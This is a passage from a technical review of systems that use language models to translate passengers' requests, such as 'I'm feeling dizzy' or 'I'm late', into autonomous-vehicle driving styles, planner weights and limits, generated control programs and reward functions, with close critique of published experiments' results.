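Retrieval helped every model with indirect requests, but by very different amounts. Qwen-2.5-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, improved from 57 to 70 correct answers out of 80. Gemma-4-31B, the largest model, improved from 67 to 69. Even without retrieval, Gemma-4-31B did slightly better than the average model with retrieval. Stored examples therefore seem most useful when the model has to be small, for instance to run on the car's own computer.

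With only 80 requests, a score of 82% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way. The gain is unlikely to be an accident of one model, because it was consistent across all seven. But all seven were tested on the same 80 requests, and a different set could give a larger or smaller gain.

### Who decides which answer is correct?

Language models also produced the stored requests and most of their labels. Eight models wrote the requests to match specified driving styles and degrees of directness. GPT-4.1 then labelled each request, and a DeepSeek model checked the label. If the intended style and both models' labels agreed, the request was added to the dataset without human review. People reviewed the rest. Bi and colleagues describe no other source of labelled requests, so the test sets presumably came from the same process.

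An accuracy of 82% therefore means that a small model agreed with larger models 82% of the time. This reasonably tests whether it understands ordinary English, but it is weak evidence about what passengers want. If the labelling models treat every mention of being late as "aggressive", retrieval will lead the small model to do the same, and its score will rise even if late passengers don't want aggressive driving. The procedure also favours clear cases, since a request on which the models disagree enters the dataset only after a person has reviewed it. Requests written by a model also have no half-finished words or background noise, whereas Okur and colleagues' commands came partly from real passengers in a moving car, where a speech recogniser had a word error rate of 13.6%.

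The choice of test requests can matter more than the choice of model. In *Drive As You Like*, Fan, Luo and colleagues (2025) had language models sort 1,000 requests into four styles. Gemma 3 12B sorted 97.1% correctly without retrieval. The same model scored 72.5% on Bi and colleagues' indirect requests and 83.8% on their mixed set, even though it had only three styles to choose from. The difference must come from the requests, the instructions or the definitions of the styles.

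An earlier experiment shows how much such definitions matter. In *Human-Centric Autonomous Systems With LLMs for User Command Reasoning*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave language models 1,099 commands and asked eight yes-or-no questions about each, such as whether it required the car to perceive its surroundings or might break traffic law. GPT-4 answered 89% of the questions correctly. Its weakest category was "in-cabin monitoring", where it made 276 errors. In 259 of them, it answered yes when the official answer was no. More than half of the 276 misclassified commands involved multimedia, such as playing the radio, which the researchers themselves had listed under in-cabin monitoring in their instructions. Yang and colleagues concede that it is hard to call these answers wrong, and "conservative" is at least as vague a label as "in-cabin monitoring".

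Yang and colleagues also counted how often a model answered all eight questions about a command correctly. GPT-4 did so for only 38% of commands, almost exactly the 39% expected if its errors were independent, which is the product of its eight separate accuracies. A keyword-based program answered 69% of the questions correctly but got all eight right for only 4% of commands. In a smaller test with GPT-3.5, including two worked examples in the prompt also raised the share of fully correct commands, from 26% to 40%, but further examples added almost nothing.

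These questions were not about driving style, but a simple calculation shows the advantage of a table of styles. If a model chose each of Apollo's twelve settings separately and was right 89% of the time, it would get all twelve right for only a quarter of requests. With a table, it makes one choice, and even if that choice is wrong, the twelve settings fit together.

### Predictable driving, lost detail

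The main advantage of a table is that engineers can test every entry in it. Bi and colleagues' car can drive in only nine ways, and they ran all nine before any passenger made a request. Even when the model misunderstands a request, the car drives in a way that has been tested. The error can still be harmful. For a carsick passenger, "aggressive" is a worse choice than "normal", but an accuracy figure counts both as equally wrong.

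*An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (Braoui, Bouali and Farhi, 2026) sorts requests into "drive faster", "drive more carefully" and "stop". The passenger confirms the choice before the car acts. GPT-4.1-mini classified 32 of 33 direct and indirect requests correctly. It misclassified one request to stop as a request for careful driving, which is one of the most serious errors it could make.

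A passenger can also get the wrong ride when the model chooses the correct style. Braoui and colleagues trained one driving program for the fast style and another for the comfortable one, and tested both on a simulated city street with a single lane in each direction. The fast program averaged 4.5 m/s and the comfortable one 4.4 m/s, but the fast program's average headway, the time gap to the vehicle ahead, was 3.0 seconds, compared with 6.4 for the comfortable one. At those speeds, a passenger who says "I'm late" and gets the fast style will save only a few seconds per kilometre, while the car follows the vehicle ahead much more closely.

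A small set of styles also merges requests that mean different things. A passenger who feels sick and one who is nervous about traffic would both get Bi and colleagues' conservative style, although the first needs smooth driving and the second may mainly want more distance. Fan and colleagues have separate conservative and comfortable styles. In their tests on 2,000 recorded scenes, the conservative style lowered the speed, while the comfortable style had the lowest jerk. They argue that a limited set of styles is reasonable because a few broad strategies can represent most common preferences.

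That is plausible for "drive more gently", but less so for "I'm late, but I get carsick". The aggressive style would make this passenger sicker, the conservative style would make them later, and the car was presumably already using the normal style. A request such as "brake earlier, but don't slow down for the bends" doesn't fit any of the three styles well either. Adding styles helps only up to a point. If braking, jerk, sideways acceleration, headway and speed could each be either standard or gentle, the table would need 32 styles, and engineers would have to test them all.

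A style label also doesn't capture the comparison in "more gently", so a passenger who repeats the request when the car is already in the conservative style gets no change. Intensity levels could solve this if engineers order them by how the car drives. But Bi and colleagues tested only whether the models chose the right style, not whether they could choose a level, and no passengers rode in the simulated car. They plan tests with people and want to replace the three levels with a continuous scale. A passenger could then get slightly gentler driving, but still couldn't ask for softer braking without also getting slower lane changes.

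## Setting the weights and limits of an optimising planner

A planner that minimises a cost function has weights and limits that can be changed one at a time, so a passenger can have softer braking without slower lane changes. Bi and colleagues stored fixed sets of these values in their style table, but a language model can also choose the values itself when the passenger speaks. *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (2025) calls this an interpretable way to customise a car, because it turns the passenger's wishes into readable weights and limits.

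### The terms of the cost function

The simulated car in Martinez-Baselga and colleagues' experiments has a cost function with six adjustable terms:

| Term | What it penalises | Engineers' weight |
|---|---|---|
| Path | Sideways distance from the reference path | 300 |
| Speed | Difference from the target speed | 2.2 |
| Steering angle | Turning the wheels far | 2.0 |
| Acceleration | Speeding up or braking hard | 0.5 |
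| Steering rate | Turning the wheels quickly | 0.1 |
| Collision risk | Estimated probability of a collision | 100 |

The penalties have different units, so a weight of 300 on the path doesn't make it 600 times as important as acceleration. No term covers jerk, sideways acceleration or headway, so the language model can reduce jolts only indirectly, by raising the penalties on acceleration and fast steering.

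A prediction program estimates where each other road user may be in the next few seconds and how likely each position is. For each road user, the planner adds up the probabilities of the positions that would mean a collision, then combines these risks into an overall collision risk. For example, two vehicles with risks of 2% and 3% give an overall risk of 1 − 0.98 × 0.97, or 4.9%. If the overall risk is above 5%, the planner adds a very large fixed penalty that the language model can't change.

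Every tenth of a second, the planner averages its trial sequences of steering and acceleration into a new plan. Each sequence's weight in the average is proportional to exp(−(*S* − *S*min) ÷ β), where *S* is the sequence's total cost, *S*min is the lowest cost among the sequences, and β sets how much more weight low-cost sequences get. If β is 1, a sequence whose cost is 3 above the lowest gets 5% of the best sequence's weight.

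### Weights, targets and limits

"Gently" can change a planner's weights, its targets or its limits, and the effects are quite different. A much simpler planner shows why. Suppose it looks one second ahead, chooses a single acceleration *a*, and minimises

*p*(*g* − *a*)² + *q* *a*²

where *g* is how far the car is below its target speed, *p* is the weight on speed and *q* the weight on acceleration. The cheapest choice is *a* = *pg* ÷ (*p* + *q*). With both weights at 1, the table shows the acceleration in m/s² for a car that is slightly below its target speed and one that is far below it.

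| Change made for "gently" | 4 m/s below target | 10 m/s below target |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Weight on acceleration raised from 1 to 3 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| Target speed lowered by 2 m/s | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Acceleration limited to 1.0 m/s² | 1.0 | 1.0 |

All three changes look equally good in the first column, but only the limit keeps the ride comfortable in the second. The heavier weight halves the acceleration to 2.5 m/s², which is still in the range that people in the comfort experiments called terrible. A weight only adds a penalty, so the planner will still allow high acceleration when the other terms outweigh it.

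With a weight, the planner can still brake hard in an emergency, because the penalty for a collision far outweighs the penalty for braking. A strict limit needs written exceptions to allow this. A weight also suits a relative request such as "more gently", because it softens whatever the car was doing before. A limit is more suitable for a comfort threshold.

Multiplying both weights, *p* and *q*, by ten doesn't change the result, because this planner's output depends only on the ratio between weights. If a passenger wants more care in every respect and the language model raises every weight by the same factor, the car will drive as it did before.

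### From LanguageMPC to a model on board

In *LanguageMPC*, Sha and colleagues had GPT-3.5 choose weights from a prepared list. The model also picked a range for acceleration and another for steering angle, and the midpoint of each became a target in the cost function. Weighting these targets more heavily made the planner follow them more closely. Other terms penalised abrupt changes in acceleration and deviations from a reference path or from a desired distance to other vehicles.

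Sha and colleagues compared this system with the same planner using fixed weights, in 25 difficult simulated scenes for each of five kinds of traffic situation. At junctions without traffic lights, collisions fell from two to none, while the average time to get through rose from 31 to 42 seconds. When an obstacle appeared suddenly, the system had three collisions, compared with eight for the fixed weights. These tests did not cover passengers' requests. For driving style, the researchers give only an illustrated example, in which the car stays behind a slower vehicle when told to drive conservatively and overtakes when told to drive aggressively.

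Miyaoka, Inoue and Nii (2023), in *ChatMPC*, used language to adjust a limit instead of a weight. Their simulated cleaning robot has to get past a vase and a toy. For each object, the planner calculates *h*, the squared distance to the object minus the square of a 0.5-metre safety margin, so *h* is positive as long as the robot stays outside the margin. In each step of 0.2 seconds, *h* may shrink by at most a fraction γ, which starts at 0.4. A robot 1.5 metres from the vase can therefore come at most 30 centimetres closer in one step. The instruction "Separate from the vase" lowers γ to 0.2, which reduces this to 14 centimetres.

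The words determine only the direction of the change. A small language model converts the sentence into an embedding, a classifier decides whether the user wants more or less distance from the vase or the toy, and a program halves or doubles γ. The program always starts from the current setting, so repeating a request changes γ further, which isn't possible with a style table. But the formula doesn't limit γ. If a user says twice that the robot needn't be so careful about the toy, γ rises from 0.4 to 0.8 and then to 1.6. Above 1, the rule allows *h* to become negative, which means the robot may enter the safety margin. This didn't happen in Miyaoka and colleagues' experiment because they made only one request about each object.

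*Hey Robot!* (Martinez-Baselga, de Groot and colleagues, 2024) returns to weights, letting a language model influence their size for a small ground robot that moves among pedestrians. GPT-4o-mini rates the importance of each cost term as a whole number from 0 to 10, and a program divides each rating by the mean of all the ratings. The model doesn't write the weights directly because language models are unreliable with numbers. It does give the target speed directly, since metres per second have a physical meaning that it handles well. It can't change the limits that prevent collisions.

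Because each rating is divided by the mean, a weight can fall even when its rating rises. The researchers tried "Be smoother" ten times, and the weights changed correctly in eight. In the other two, the model raised the ratings for smooth acceleration and turning but raised those for following the path even more. Suppose five ratings all start at 5, which makes every weight 1. If the two comfort ratings rise to 7, the two path ratings rise to 9 and the fifth stays at 5, the mean becomes 7.4 and the comfort weights fall to 0.95.

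In separate tests, the researchers measured how the robot moved, with ten simulated runs for each instruction:

| Instruction | Mean speed (m/s) | Mean acceleration (m/s²) | Closest distance to a person (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond following the path | 2.49 | 0.51 | 0.22 |
| "Drive carefully." | 1.38 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Keep at least 1.5 metres from pedestrians | 1.74 | 0.38 | 1.16 |

"Drive carefully" made the robot much slower and smoother, but the robot also passed closer to people, which most users would not want from a careful driver. The third instruction asked for a minimum of 1.5 metres, and the robot came within 1.16 metres on average. The language model could express the distance only as a weighted term in the cost function, so the planner traded it off against other objectives, whereas someone who says "at least" wants a limit. No run ended in a collision, which is consistent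 with the language model being unable to change the collision limits.

In *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Systems with On-Board Deployed Large Language Models*, Baumann, Hu and colleagues (2025) run the language model on board a one-tenth-scale racing car. The model first checks whether about two seconds of the car's recorded positions and speeds match the request. If they don't, it writes a short correction in words, and a second prompt turns this into new settings for the planner. In principle, a request for a smoother ride would change nothing if the car were already driving smoothly.

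The second step can change both weights and true limits. The prompt lists each one with its permitted range and default. Maximum forward acceleration, for example, can be set between 0 and 20 m/s² and is normally 5. The system also retrieves stored hints, one of which recommends low limits on sideways acceleration, forward acceleration and braking to reduce jerk. Of the systems described so far, this one has the most direct way to turn "gently" into a softer ride. But the language model can also loosen these limits, raising maximum forward acceleration to as much as four times its default.

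Baumann and colleagues tested the instruction "Reduce jerkyness!" in a simulator and measured the car's acceleration, which they wanted as close to zero as possible. For Qwen2.5, a model with 7 billion parameters, the typical (root-mean-square) acceleration was:

| Version | Acceleration (m/s²) |
|---|---|
| Default settings, no language model | 1.5 |
| Language model alone | 2.0 |
| With stored hints | 1.4 |
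| With hints and extra training on examples | 1.1 |
| The same, compressed to run on the car | 1.5 |

Without hints, the model made the ride rougher. Hints and extra training helped, but compression, which stores the model's numbers less precisely, apparently removed the improvement. The compressed model did well on other tasks and cut the error in holding a requested speed from 1.6 to 0.2 m/s. Baumann and colleagues warn that results vary from run to run, so the exact figures matter less than the contrast between the tasks.

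The compressed model took about 5.5 seconds to answer on the car's computer. A smaller model isn't necessarily faster. In *Before Parc Fermé*, Benfenati, Azimi and colleagues (2026) removed parts of the language models in a later version of the same system. In one case, removing a fifth of the model that sets the planner's parameters raised its response time from 4.1 to 8.2 seconds because it wrote longer answers. The researchers suggest having the model list only the settings it is changing.

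### From "I'm feeling dizzy" to six weights

Martinez-Baselga and colleagues (2026) applied the rating method from *Hey Robot!* to a full-sized simulated car in traffic and added a step in which the passenger confirms the change. GPT-4o-mini receives descriptions of the scene and each cost term, along with the current settings, the earlier conversation and the new request. The prompt also includes a few rules of thumb, such as putting less weight on speed if the car should be slow and ready to brake. The model restates what the passenger wants, rates each of the six terms with a whole number from 1 to 10, gives a target speed, and describes the change without technical language.

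A program then converts the ratings:

weight = engineers' weight × rating ÷ mean rating

For "I'm feeling dizzy", the six ratings add up to 35, so their mean is 5.83. Acceleration has a rating of 7, which gives a weight of 0.5 × 7 ÷ 5.83 = 0.60. When the passenger later says "I'm feeling better now, you can drive normally", the mean is 5.33 and acceleration has a rating of 5, which gives 0.5 × 5 ÷ 5.33 = 0.47. These are all six:

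| Term | Dizzy: rating | Dizzy: weight | Normal: rating | Normal: weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 5 | 1.89 | 7 | 2.89 |
| Acceleration | 7 | 0.60 | 5 | 0.47 |
| Steering rate | 7 | 0.12 | 5 | 0.09 |
| Steering angle | 6 | 2.06 | 5 | 1.88 |
| Path | 5 | 257 | 5 | 281 |
| Collision risk | 5 | 86 | 5 | 94 |

The target speed is 10 m/s in both cases, but the planner gives less weight to reaching it quickly when the passenger is dizzy. This is a sensible reading of the remark, and the ratings move in the right direction.

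The collision-risk weight is lower for the dizzy passenger, 86 instead of 94, although the model rated collision risk 5 both times. The other ratings rose, which raised the mean that every weight is divided by. Dividing all the weights by the same number doesn't change the ratios between them, but it keeps the total cost in a range that suits the planner. If all costs were very small compared with β, good and bad sequences would count almost equally in the average.

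The higher rating for acceleration does change how much collision risk the planner accepts, because it raises the penalty for braking relative to the penalty for a possible collision. The paper doesn't give the exact form of the acceleration penalty, but planners commonly square the acceleration. In that case, braking at 2 m/s² with the dizzy settings adds a penalty of 0.60 × 4 = 2.4, the same as a collision risk of 2.8%. With the normal settings the penalty is 1.9, the same as a risk of 2.0%. Leaving the other terms aside, the planner would accept a somewhat higher risk of collision before braking that hard for a dizzy passenger. Both risks are below the 5% threshold, so the large fixed penalty doesn't apply. A passenger who asks for comfort probably doesn't expect to be less safe as a result, and wouldn't learn this from the model's description.

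The passenger first hears or reads the plain-language description. The dizzy passenger is told that the car will turn more gently and won't accelerate or brake suddenly, and is asked whether that is what they meant. Each time the passenger says no and explains, the model tries again with the objection and its earlier answer in the prompt. The program passes the weights to the planner only after the passenger agrees. The passenger can also make new requests during the drive, such as keeping the smoother steering but reacting faster.

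The confirmation lets the passenger correct a misunderstood request before the car acts on it. When a passenger said "I am running super late, be super fast", the model promised sharper turns and quicker lane changes. The passenger replied "No, keep it safe though, there is a lot of traffic", and the model raised the collision-risk rating and lowered the target speed from 15 to 12 m/s. But the passenger approves only a description of the driving, and can't tell whether the ratings match that description or whether the weights will produce the promised driving.

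### Does the ride follow the weights?

Martinez-Baselga and colleagues had the car merge into a lane of moving traffic with each set of weights. The surrounding vehicles' speed profile was the same each time. They conclude that requests for comfort lowered acceleration and steering rate, but their own measurements don't support this for the two clearest cases:

| Request | Mean speed (m/s) | Mean acceleration, ignoring sign (m/s²) | Mean steering rate (rad/s) |
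|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm feeling dizzy." | 3.33 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| "I'm feeling better now, you can drive normally." | 3.50 | 0.22 | 0.62 |
| "Be conservative." | 3.14 | 0.28 | 0.71 |
| "I am running late." | 3.53 | 0.24 | 0.70 |
| "We are very late, please be quick." | 3.52 | 0.28 | 0.85 |

The car drove more slowly for the dizzy passenger than in the normal run, but it accelerated more and moved the steering faster. It accelerated slightly less for "I am running late" than for the dizzy passenger. "Be conservative" produced the slowest merge, with as much acceleration as "We are very late, please be quick".

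Judging by the simple one-second planner described above, the dizzy settings should have reduced acceleration by about 12% compared with the normal ones, but mean acceleration in the simulated merge was about 14% higher.

Martinez-Baselga and colleagues also treat a shorter distance travelled during the merge as a sign of smoothness. In every row of their results, however, the distance is the mean speed multiplied by about 14.8 seconds, so it adds no information about comfort beyond the mean speed.

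Several things could explain why the ride did not match the weights. The traffic moved at far less than 10 m/s, so the speed term kept pushing the car to accelerate whatever the passenger wanted. A car that reacts less readily may fall behind its gap and then have to catch up. The planner's random sampling may also make the steering jittery. A mean steering rate of 0.67 radians (38 degrees) per second is surprisingly high for a slow merge, unless the unit is wrong.

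Chance alone may explain the differences. The paper reports one value per request for 12 merges in a single scene, with no repeated runs and no measure of spread. In one merge, the passenger answered the description for "I'm feeling dizzy" with "No, I'm feeling better now, you can drive normally" before the car changed anything. The resulting ratings were close to those in the normal run, with speed at 6 instead of 7, acceleration at 4 instead of 5 and the other four the same. If the results are in the same order as the settings (their labels are off by one), this merge averaged 3.26 m/s, slower than the one for the dizzy passenger. The expected improvement in comfort did not appear, even though the model interpreted the requests correctly and changed the weights sensibly, but the figures don't show that comfort requests make the ride rougher.

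The small racing car provides more evidence that smoothness is harder to obtain than speed. Boyle, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *RobotxR1*, trained the language model on the driving that its settings produced. After each answer, the simulated car drove a lap with the new settings, and the model received a reward for reducing the error below that of the default settings. Training took place on a circular track and testing on a more complicated one, with five differently worded requests for each task:

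| Task | GPT-4o, no driving practice | 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, trained on laps |
|---|---|---|
| Holding a requested speed | 93% | 90% |
| Reversing | 98% | 91% |
| Keeping to the centre of the track | 5% | 40% |
| Driving smoothly | 38% | 32% |
| Average reduction in error | 58.5% | 63.3% |

The small model has the better average but is slightly worse at driving smoothly. Speed and reversing are easy to control because each has its own limit in the planner. To make the car reverse, the model only has to restrict the speed to negative values. Smoothness depends on several settings and on the track.

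Practice helped most where training on examples alone had failed. Boyle and colleagues trained an even smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, only on example answers from GPT-4o. When asked for smooth driving, it raised the car's acceleration from 1.77 to 4.01 m/s², although the planner could read and apply all its answers. The model had evidently learned to write plausible settings without learning what they do to the car. After practising on simulated laps, it reduced acceleration to 1.36 m/s².

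These scores may not reflect comfort well. Benfenati and colleagues, who repeated the evaluation with 1,576 randomly varied prompts for each version of their models, call deviation from zero acceleration a proxy for smooth driving, but a car that stands still would score perfectly. The measure also seems to leave out sideways acceleration, even though one of the five test requests was "Reduce lateral acceleration". On the circular track, the car drove at about 3.9 m/s and its measured acceleration was 0.38 m/s². If that included sideways acceleration, the track would need a radius of at least 40 metres, which is implausible for a car the size of a shoebox.

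On the physical car, Boyle and colleagues first changed the settings by hand so that the car swerved from side to side, then asked the model to "Drive smoothly at 2 m/s". The car soon did so. The model had set a maximum speed of 2 m/s and five weights, all identical to the defaults it later gave for "Drive normal again". The word "smoothly" therefore produced no setting beyond normal driving. The ride improved because the defaults replaced the hand-set values, so if the car had been driving normally to begin with, only its speed would have changed.

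### A merge that ended in a collision

The language model can also set the weights from a description of the scene, without a passenger request. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues tested this on a motorway ramp, where the car had to let a vehicle that wouldn't make room go past, then merge behind it and speed up. They wrote two descriptions. In the first, the car had to put safety before progress and be ready to stop. In the second, which ended with "No immediate collision risk is present", the car had already joined the lane and should accelerate quickly.

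With the first description, the car waited at a safe distance and merged, but was slow to pick up speed afterwards. With the second, it collided with the other vehicle. The second description was false at that point because the car had not yet merged, and the language model had no way to check it.

Martinez-Baselga and colleagues explain the crash by the low priority that the second description gave to collision risk. The weights make this more specific:

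| Term | Engineers' weight | Safety first | "No immediate collision risk" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision risk | 100 | 150 | 100 |
| Speed | 2.2 | 1.24 | 3.08 |
| Acceleration | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.30 |

In the run that ended in a collision, the collision-risk weight matched the engineers' own value and was higher than in the dizzy or normal run, so checking that weight alone would not have revealed a problem. The danger came from the other weights, which favoured reaching 10 m/s more strongly and penalised hard acceleration less.

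The large fixed penalty for risks above 5% was also in force, but it did not prevent the crash. Such a penalty works only if the planner finds at least one sequence that avoids it. If every sequence it tries exceeds the threshold for the same length of time, the penalty raises all their costs, including *S*min, by the same amount and no longer affects which sequence the planner chooses. The speed and comfort terms then influence the choice again. It is unclear whether this happened on the ramp, but it is one way even a huge weight can fail to act as a limit.

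In a third run, the car used the cautious weights while it waited and the faster ones once it had merged, and it completed the manoeuvre without a collision. This solution requires switching descriptions at the right moment, and the researchers leave that to a person or a program that classifies the scene. If either switches two seconds too early, the planner again receives weights meant for an empty lane. The passenger's confirmation offers little protection, because a promise to speed up and match the traffic sounds reasonable. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues propose that future work add a safety filter to check the planned motion separately.

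## Generating programs and reward functions from a request

Weights and limits set how the car drives from now on, but a passenger who says "ease off until we are past the school, then carry on as before" wants the change to end once the car has passed the school. A program written by a language model can express this. *Language2Drive* (2026), a benchmark of how well driving models follow instructions, puts single actions, "persistent behaviors" and "long-horizon programs" in separate categories.

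A program for the school request might look like this:

```
def ease_off_past_school():
    usual_speed = get_target_speed()
    set_target_speed(usual_speed * 0.7)
    while not has_passed("school"):
        yield autopilot()
    set_target_speed(usual_speed)
```

The program stores the current target speed, lowers it by 30%, and then loops until the car has passed the school. In each round, `yield` pauses the program for one step while the ordinary driving software controls the car. The last line restores the stored speed. The language model has to run only once, to write the program, which then checks the car's position at every step without calling the model again.

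Even these few lines contain guesses. The passenger never mentioned 30%. If the car turns off before it reaches the school, the loop never ends and the car stays slow for the rest of the trip. If the speed limit has dropped in the meantime, "as before" restores a speed that is now too high.

### The functions a program may call

All the functions in the example except `has_passed`, which is invented, come from *LaMPilot* (Ma, Cui and colleagues, 2023), a system built for a simulator. Its approach came from robotics, where language models were already writing control code. The prompt contains the passenger's request, a description of the scene in words and the documentation of the functions the model may use. The model writes out its reasoning and then the program.

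Some functions report the car's own state, some detect lanes and other vehicles, some plan a route, and the control functions turn the program's decisions into vehicle commands. Engineers wrote all of them with conventional planning and control methods, so the language model never steers or brakes directly. If a program stops with an error, the car switches to a standard autopilot.

The simplest programs do no more than a list of settings could, such as lowering the target speed by 5. Overtaking shows what the extra machinery is for. In Ma and colleagues' main example, the car is in the left of two lanes at 31.1 m/s, 44.9 metres behind another car at the same speed, and the passenger asks it to go around that car using the right lane. These are the lines of GPT-style code that matter, in order:

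| Code | Effect |
|---|---|
| `right_lane = get_right_lane(ego_vehicle)` | Looks up the lane to the right |
| `target_vehicle = detect_front_vehicle_in(current_lane)` | Remembers which car to pass |
| `if right_lane is None` | If there is no such lane, tells the passenger and ends; a similar check covers a missing car |
| `if is_safe_enter(right_lane)` | Checks whether the lane is free |
| `set_target_lane(right_lane)` | If it is free, starts the lane change and leaves the first loop |
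| `yield autopilot()` | If it isn't, drives normally for one step, then checks again |
| `if distance_to_target < 0` | In a second loop, checks whether the other car is still ahead |
| `set_target_speed(get_speed_of(target_vehicle) * 1.5)` | If so, sets the speed to 1.5 times the other car's and drives one step |
| `else: break` | Otherwise ends the program |

The waiting loop is the useful part because it lets the program make the car wait for a gap and then move over to pass one particular vehicle, which no set of weights can do.

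The program runs without errors and does what the passenger asked, but it raises the target speed to one and a half times 31.1 m/s, which is 46.7 m/s or 168 km/h, without looking up the speed limit. It also never lowers the target speed again, so the target stays at 168 km/h after the car has passed, unless other software intervenes. Ma and colleagues explain that the second loop begins once the car is in the right lane, but the code raises the target speed as soon as the lane change starts, while the car is still behind the one it is meant to pass.

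### How well the programs drove

Ma and colleagues also published a benchmark of 4,900 simulated scenes, 500 of them reserved for testing. Each has a short instruction, a starting situation and a goal that a program can check. The instructions average 7.6 words:

| Task | Scenes |
|---|---|
| Choosing a route at a junction | 1,500 |
| Changing the distance to the vehicle ahead | 1,200 |
| Changing speed | 1,200 |
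| Changing lane | 400 |
| Overtaking | 400 |
| Pulling over | 200 |

The benchmark excludes requests such as "drive more gently". Cui and colleagues explain in their later account of it that reviewers rejected any instruction that was ambiguous or didn't correspond to exactly one goal. The benchmark therefore tests whether a model can write code for a clear request, but not whether it can work out what a vague one means.

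A drive fails if it takes longer than 60 seconds. Successful drives get a quality score from 0 to 100, of which half depends on time to collision, 30% on steady speed and 20% on finishing quickly. The overall driving score is

success rate × average quality − 500 × collision rate

so every percentage point of collisions costs 5 points.

The time-to-collision part gives a drive 100 if its lowest time to collision, τ, stays above 2 seconds, and 100 − 1/τ otherwise, so a drive that comes within half a second of a crash still scores 98. The formula for τ also gives the time until two vehicles are closest to each other, whether or not they would touch. When a car safely passes another in the next lane, τ shrinks towards zero, and a reading taken 0.02 seconds before the two are level lowers the score to 50. The steadiness part penalises any change of speed, including one the passenger requested.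 Completion and collision rates are more informative than the combined score.

The researchers ran each model with the documentation alone, then with three example programs written by a person. In a third version, a person watched the car drive and commented, and the model revised its program. If the person was satisfied, the program went into a store from which the system could retrieve it for similar requests. Each model practised on 100 scenes in this way. The table shows tasks completed, followed by the driving score:

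| Model | Documentation only | Three examples | Human feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 72.4%, 28.5 | 84.7%, 55.9 | 92.7%, 64.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 74.5%, 39.1 | 80.6%, 52.6 | 87.3%, 60.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 40.8%, 27.8 | 83.7%, 41.2 | 80.9%, 54.2 |
| PaLM 2 | 35.7%, 12.8 | 71.4%, 36.6 | 45.5%, 35.6 |
| Llama 2 | 20.4%, 17.3 | 63.3%, 39.6 | 32.7%, 21.4 |

A person driving with the keyboard completed 98.0% and scored 84.6. A car-following formula that did not use the passenger's requests completed 20.4% and scored 17.3. Llama 2 with documentation only had the same results, probably because its programs failed so often that the autopilot did most of the driving.

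Three examples helped every model. Feedback raised completion only for the two GPT-4 models and roughly halved it for Llama 2. This may be because the store keeps only programs that satisfied someone, and the weaker models may have produced few of those.

The collision rates are based on very few crashes. No system's rate exceeded 4.1%, and although the test set has 500 scenes, 500 runs could not have produced the reported percentages. The smallest scene counts that could produce all of them are 98 for the first two columns and 110 for the last. If those counts are right, GPT-4 crashed four times with documentation only and once in each of the other versions, and its improvement from 84.7% to 92.7% is about as large as chance alone could plausibly produce.

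These scores date from October and November 2023, and current models write far better code. *LLM4AD* repeats them unchanged but adds a test on 26 routes in CARLA, a more realistic simulator. The score in this test is the share of the route completed, multiplied by a factor that falls with every collision or red light run. The language model scored 0 without examples, 17.3 with three, and 65.4 with 50 stored programs from human feedback. A driving program trained by trial and error scored 63.4. Stored programs evidently mattered much more in CARLA than in the simpler simulator. But CARLA supplied an exact description of the scene, which a real car would have to obtain from its sensors. *DrivingBench* (2026) uses a different interface, in which current vision-language models drive a real Toyota Corolla through a set of tools, so its results can't be compared with those of 2023.

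### Writing the reward instead of the driving

A language model can also write code that scores driving, which a training program then uses to train a neural network to drive. This code, called a reward function, gives the car points at every moment. For example, it might deduct one point for each m/s below the target speed and five for each m/s³ of jerk. The training program lets the network drive through many situations and adjusts the network until it collects as many points as possible. The resulting network, known as a policy, then drives the car.

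A reward function resembles a planner's cost function with the sign reversed. However, a new reward function affects the driving only after training has finished, while a planner can use a new cost weight immediately.

*From Words to Wheels* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2024) deals with this delay by keeping a database of driving styles. Each entry holds a reward function, the policy trained on it, and statistics on how that policy drives. When a passenger says "I'm late. Hurry up!", GPT-4o picks the three most relevant entries. If one of them has already served a similar request, the car uses its policy immediately. Otherwise the model writes new reward functions by adapting the one in the closest entry, and it can change that function's logic as well as its numbers. The car uses the closest existing policy while new policies are trained on these functions.

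After training, the system runs the policies on held-out traffic recordings. GPT-4o chooses the two measures that matter most for the request, such as speed and jerk, and compares each policy with ordinary human driving. A new policy replaces the temporary one only if it fits the request better.

Han and colleagues tested this only for following another vehicle, using drone recordings of German motorways. When they asked for aggressive, normal and conservative driving, speed, acceleration and gap mostly changed as expected. But the aggressive style had a longer headway, and the normal style had more jerk. The researchers suspect that the language model gave these measures too little priority, which is a risk if it checks only two measures.

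In a harder test, all the styles that suited the request were removed, leaving only conservative and normal ones. The system still responded to "I'm going to be late for the train" by driving faster and accelerating harder, which a fixed table of styles can't do.

Ten licensed drivers then watched pairs of clips, one showing the system's driving and the other a standard car-following formula, and chose which fitted the request better:

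| Request | New style | Formula | No difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late for a date | 72% | 12.5% | 15.5% |
| Carsick, wants a smooth ride | 64% | 10.5% | 25.5% |
| As fast as possible | 72.5% | 8.5% | 19% |
| Safety first, plenty of time | 79.5% | 3.5% | 17% |
| Cars behind are honking | 72% | 11% | 17% |

The system won clearly, but only against a baseline that didn't use the request. The volunteers didn't compare its driving with the styles already in the database, so the test doesn't show that writing a new reward function works better than choosing a stored style. The carsick request had the weakest result, perhaps because smoothness is hard to see in a clip and the volunteers couldn't feel the ride.

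Han and colleagues also checked each step of the model's answers to 40 requests. The model identified the passenger's priorities correctly in 39 but wrote a reasonable reward function in only 34, so understanding the passenger was again the easier part. It misread "You are allowing a large gap with the vehicle in front" and made repeated mistakes with negative values of acceleration and jerk.

A reward function suits a lasting preference much better than a remark made mid-trip. If a passenger says "ease off until we are past the school", the car will probably be well past the school before a policy has been trained. Training is also wasteful for a wish that lasts two minutes. A commuter who always wants softer braking benefits from the trained policy on every later trip, and engineers can test it before it drives anyone. The database makes stored styles easy to reuse. After the researchers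 stored a style for a dizzy passenger who wanted a smooth ride, the system retrieved it for passengers who were carsick, having breakfast or watching a film. Overall, it retrieved the right entry for 14 of 15 similar requests.

### Is readable code safer?

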